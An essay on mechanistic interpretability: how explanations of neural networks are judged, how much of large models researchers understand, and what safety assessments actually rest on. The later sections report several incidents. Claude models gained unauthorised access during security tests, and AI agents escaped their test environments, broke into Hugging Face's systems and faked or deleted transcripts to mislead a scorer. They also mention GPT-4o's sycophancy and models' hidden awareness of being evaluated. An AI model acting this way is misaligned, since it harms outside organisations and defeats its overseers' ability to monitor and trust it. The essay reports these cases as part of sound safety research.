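Some researchers would rather improve the methods than add statistics. Méloux and coauthors reply that many improvements so far, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) also takes a statistical view, but treats explanations as statistics for answering simple questions about a model. The two approaches are compatible for questions about what the network does on ordinary inputs. But a claim that a particular neuron sets off the alarm is about what would happen if someone changed that neuron, so it needs evidence from interventions.

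Others reasonably judge explanations by their usefulness, but a random network may produce results that look just as useful, so this test also needs a baseline. The paper exempts exploratory work, which produces hypotheses for others to test. It also argues that the checks are practical even for large models, since analysts can randomise a few layers or shuffle the labels without retraining.

Few researchers seem to state the assumptions under which their evidence would single out their explanation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten papers and found none with a section on these assumptions. Many offered a good test score instead, which Lin and Liu argue is not enough to single out an explanation. They chose the ten papers deliberately, but a check of 30 papers by two people found a similar pattern.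 *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in statistics, reports no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or likely to generalise.

Researchers have made more progress on margins of error. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) presents a technique that attaches statistical guarantees to the results of ablations and swaps. The guarantees hold even if researchers watch the results come in and shift their tests towards suspected failures. Applied to circuits in GPT-2 small, the technique also shows when an apparent difference between two methods is too small to support a conclusion. The guarantees cover only the inputs and interventions that researchers specify. If the bank specified only ordinary transfers, the circuit with neuron A and the circuit with neuron B would both get a perfect score.

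## Whether understanding the parts predicts the whole model

To show that their assistant is interpretable, the bank's analysts have to explain its answers well enough to predict what it will do with other inputs. Describing nearly every neuron isn't enough, even if every description has passed the tests for a good explanation.

### Three levels of understanding

A tenant can know every word in a lease without knowing what it commits them to. Suppose one clause lets the tenant leave with two months' notice, and another, ten pages later, allows departures only on 31 December. A tenant who gives notice on 31 October pays two more months of rent, but one who gives notice on 30 November pays thirteen, because the notice period runs past 31 December and the next permitted departure is a year later.

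People can understand a network at three similar levels:

- Labelling a part means stating what a neuron, feature or attention head responds to, or what it adds to the output. In the lease, this is knowing the words.
- Explaining one output means tracing which parts produced a particular answer, and how. The tenant does this after receiving a bill for thirteen months and finding the two clauses behind it.
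- Predicting behaviour means working out what the model will do with inputs that nobody has tried, as the tenant could have done before choosing a date.

Goodfire tested its neuron descriptions well, but they are labels. Anthropic's graph of the Dallas question explains one output, and it also helped researchers predict what would happen if they swapped Texas for California. The bank, however, needs to predict how the model will respond to anything its staff might type.

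Even in the kiosk network, correct labels aren't enough to make these predictions. Neuron A responds to warm, dry weather, and neuron B lowers the estimate on cold, rainy days. On a day with 10 degrees and three hours of rain, A is off and B's activation is 4, so the estimate is −0.5 × 4 + 0.5 = −1.5, or minus 150 ice creams. The owner can't tell from the two labels that the estimate will be negative and has to do the calculation, which is easy with nine parameters.

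In a large network some labels will also be wrong. Suppose 90% of an analyst's labels are right, the mistakes are independent, and an explanation holds only if every label in it is right. An explanation with 10 parts then holds 35% of the time, and one with 100 parts about 0.003% of the time. The odds are better in a real network, because many small mistakes make no difference and some parts back up others. But an explanation with more parts still has more chances to be wrong, so it matters whether it needs about 100 neurons, as Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement, or the 286,000 per token that inneratom-ai had to keep in the largest Gemma 3 model.

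### How much do researchers understand?

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of making AI safe, responded to Cammarata's essay by estimating that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. He also thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim That AI Models May Be Easier* (2026). Dario Amodei's guess was higher, at "maybe" 3%, according to The Algorithmic Bridge.

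There is no agreed unit for a model's "workings", so both numbers are better read as judgements than as measurements. Researchers have published more definite figures, but each counts something different:

| Source | What the figure counts | Figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cammarata | Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B with one main job | about 90% |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Prompts for which a circuit graph gave satisfying insight | about 25% |
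| Gao and colleagues | Training compute needed to match GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder inserted | 10% of the original |
| Amodei | How networks work, overall | maybe 3% |
| Hilton | The inner workings of top models | less than 0.01% |

Cammarata and Hilton could therefore both be right. A million neurons form about 500 billion pairs, so an analyst could label most of the neurons and still know almost nothing about how they work together.

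The size of the models is another reason for pessimism. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* doubts that anyone can condense them into an explanation short enough for a person to work with, perhaps a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. A kilobyte is a billionth of a terabyte. Even condensing a terabyte to 0.01% of its size would leave 100 megabytes, about as much text as 170 long books. Researchers want a description that is both detailed and short, but the article argues that they may not be able to have both.

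File size is a rough guide, though, because some of what a network does can be summarised. The algorithm for adding modulo 113 takes four steps to describe, and an operator can know how a model looks up capitals without listing every capital. No one knows how much of a language model can be summarised like this.

An operator may also need only a small part of the explanation. Understanding the mechanism for deception, which could be far less than 0.01% of the network, might be enough to warn the operator when a model is deceiving a user. But it is hard to know that no other mechanism also produces deception. In the bank's alarm network, an analyst could understand neuron A perfectly and still fail to predict an alarm set off by neuron B.

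Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who later criticised Cammarata's essay, defends the field against people who think understanding is impossible in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025). He argues that networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on, because networks are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves". This description overstates how much people designed, since training set the weights, and an agent that browses the web isn't a closed system. But Potts is right that the failure of current methods doesn't rule out better ones.

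Potts also rejects the complaint that interpretability never improves models. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus found the best image classifier of its time by using a new method for tracing a network's outputs. More recently, the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, which are an alternative to the transformer. So partial understanding can help people who design networks. But they can test an idea by training a new model and measuring how well it does, without having to predict everything the model will do.

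Cammarata's response to the amount of work is to have AI agents run experiments on neurons and circuits. An analyst who spent one second on each neuron would need 79 hours for a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model, but a thousand agents working at that speed would need less than five minutes. AI agents have already written Goodfire's neuron descriptions. Agents are well suited to labelling neurons because a computer can score each label against the neuron's activations. A prediction about the whole model is harder to score when it concerns a situation that hasn't happened yet.

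### Readable to whom?

Goodfire tested its descriptions by giving them to another model, so the results show that the neurons are readable to a model. A person could read any one description, but could not read a million and work out what they imply together. An operator who left that job to AI agents would need a way to check their conclusions.

People can also learn from a network without reading a description of it. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has turned to teaching people some of what networks have learned. Her approach uses the zone of proximal development, a term from education for the tasks a learner can manage with help but not yet alone. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) describes how Kim tried this with chess grandmasters and AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess-playing system. The grandmasters learned AlphaZero's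 concepts by solving puzzles based on board positions, without any verbal explanation.

The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they understood some of the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves, though it was hard to judge how completely. This is good evidence that a network can contain knowledge that experts lack but can learn. It is weaker evidence that the grandmasters understood the network, because a player can learn when a certain kind of sacrifice works without knowing how AlphaZero computes its moves or in which positions it would make mistakes.

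The experiment also depended on its participants. A beginner at chess would probably have got little from the same puzzles, so "readable" has to mean readable to someone with enough knowledge. Most sciences have no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and their researchers have to explain their methods to colleagues. Similarly, a loan officer at the bank who had developed a good feel for the network's decisions still couldn't tell a rejected applicant the reason.

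Mario Krenn, a researcher in Tübingen who works on AI for physics, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can't understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand things from first principles. But he thinks tools, possibly AI tools, could break these solutions into manageable pieces.

### Inputs nobody has tried

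The difficulty of predicting a network's behaviour depends partly on how many possible inputs it has. The network that adds modulo 113 accepts only 12,769 pairs of numbers, so a researcher can run it on all of them. A language model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens has about 10^5301 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of these, so researchers need an explanation that predicts what the model will do on the rest.

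This is why testingthewaters thinks the choice of texts matters so much in interpretability research. An explanation that works on familiar text may fail on unfamiliar text. One test the post proposes is to invent a small world with random hidden rules, show the model a list of observations from it and ask for the next one. The model has to learn the rules from the prompt, so an analyst can't rely on having seen its neurons respond to similar text. testingthewaters adds that outsiders don't know whether Goodfire's methods work on the leading companies' models, whose designs are secret.

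By the same argument, restricting a model's inputs could make the conclusion easier to establish. If the bank used its model only to sort mortgage forms with fixed fields, the analysts would have far fewer situations to anticipate than with an assistant that accepts any question. Fixing the weights and keeping logs without restricting the inputs wouldn't be enough.

Some evidence suggests that reading a model's internals can lead to predictions beyond the tested inputs. In Shone and Dunlap's experiment, the auditor that used neuron readings identified the Israeli food behaviour without ever triggering it. The bank needs this kind of prediction, but finding one planted behaviour doesn't show that an auditor has found everything.

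Mathematical proof would be a stricter standard. AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), a podcast interview, discusses a plan to judge interpretability by whether it helps people prove things about a model. One can prove how often the addition network is right by running it on all 12,769 pairs. Someone who understands its algorithm may be able to cover many pairs in one step, and how much this shortens the proof measures their understanding. But the proof has to assume the worst possible value for any part they can't explain, which weakens the guarantee.

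Hilton's organisation hopes to estimate behaviour from a network's internals without a full proof. A simple example shows how this could work. Suppose a neuron receives two independent inputs, x and y, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and fires when 3x + 4y is greater than 25. The sum has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √(9 + 16) = 5, so the neuron fires only when the sum is more than five standard deviations above its mean. This happens about once in 3.5 million cases. A test on 10,000 cases would have only a 0.3% chance of including one, but the calculation requires only the weights and the distribution of the inputs.

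Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes how researchers might do this for a powerful AI:

1. They monitor training to detect structure as the model acquires it.
2. They turn that structure into advice for a program that estimates the model's behaviour.
3. They combine the program with a description of the likely inputs to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.
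4. They train the model to make this probability smaller.

Winer calls this a hoped-for pipeline and presents it as a personal view. It is much harder than the example with one neuron, because ReLU turns a normal distribution into a non-normal one, neurons in later layers depend on each other, and nobody has a formula for what users type. If it worked, the bank would know how likely its assistant was to fail badly without anyone labelling a neuron. That would be a better reason to trust the assistant than a test on 10,000 cases. But the staff still couldn't explain a particular answer, so the assistant wouldn't be interpretable in the sense the conclusion requires.

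### What safety judgements rest on

In August 2025 Potts wrote that interpretability had not come close to making AI safer for people. His example was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had become extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI corrected it by improving the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, analysis of circuits or activations played no part.

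If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risk, Potts would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AIs trying to make the model misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expected such tests to fail eventually as stakes rose and situations became more adversarial.

Since then, Anthropic has used interpretability in at least one pre-release assessment, when its natural language autoencoders revealed unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. Evaluators can use a finding like this to judge how far to trust their tests, but not to predict what the model will do after release, so they still have to decide mostly on other evidence.

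Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses many kinds of evidence to make such a judgement. It argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low, based on claims about what the models can do, how they behave and how well safeguards would limit the damage. One claim is that severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to cause trouble, the way it trained the current models, and an assessment of the models themselves. Evidence from inside a model could strengthen the last of these most directly.

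In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument on behalf of the evaluation group METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

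The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication or redacted it, but did neither. The review's conclusion matters for premise 4 because limited capability is a reason for confidence that doesn't require understanding the model, and that reason will weaken as models improve. Anthropic lists the possibility of sudden capability changes with scale as a limitation of its argument. A company that could predict its models' behaviour from their internals would have a longer-lasting reason for confidence.

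Investigators of real incidents have also relied heavily on text. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was among relevant transcripts that the search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no other incidents as severe.

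Searching transcripts is a sensible way to find out what a model did, and it can cover far more conversations than anyone could analyse neuron by neuron. It works less well if the model has tampered with the text. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), their evidence consisted mainly of about 1,300 transcripts and a message board the agents had used. The agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found small successful fakes in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones.

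Henry searched METR's 91-page report and found no mention of activations or interpretability. OpenAI's report didn't mention them either. He concludes that, as far as the reports show, nobody read the model's internals. Someone may have tried without the reports mentioning it, but it would have been hard because METR couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

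Henry thinks monitoring the agents' written reasoning would still have helped. OpenAI said its monitoring system, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Henry also accepts that tools for reading internals are immature. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by the Google DeepMind team, says that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act as agents and reason at length, like those in this incident.

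The incident also shows a weakness in saving only the text and recomputing the activations when something goes wrong. The investigators would have needed a working copy of the model and an accurate transcript. Where an agent had altered the transcript, the recomputed activations would have differed from those in the original conversation.
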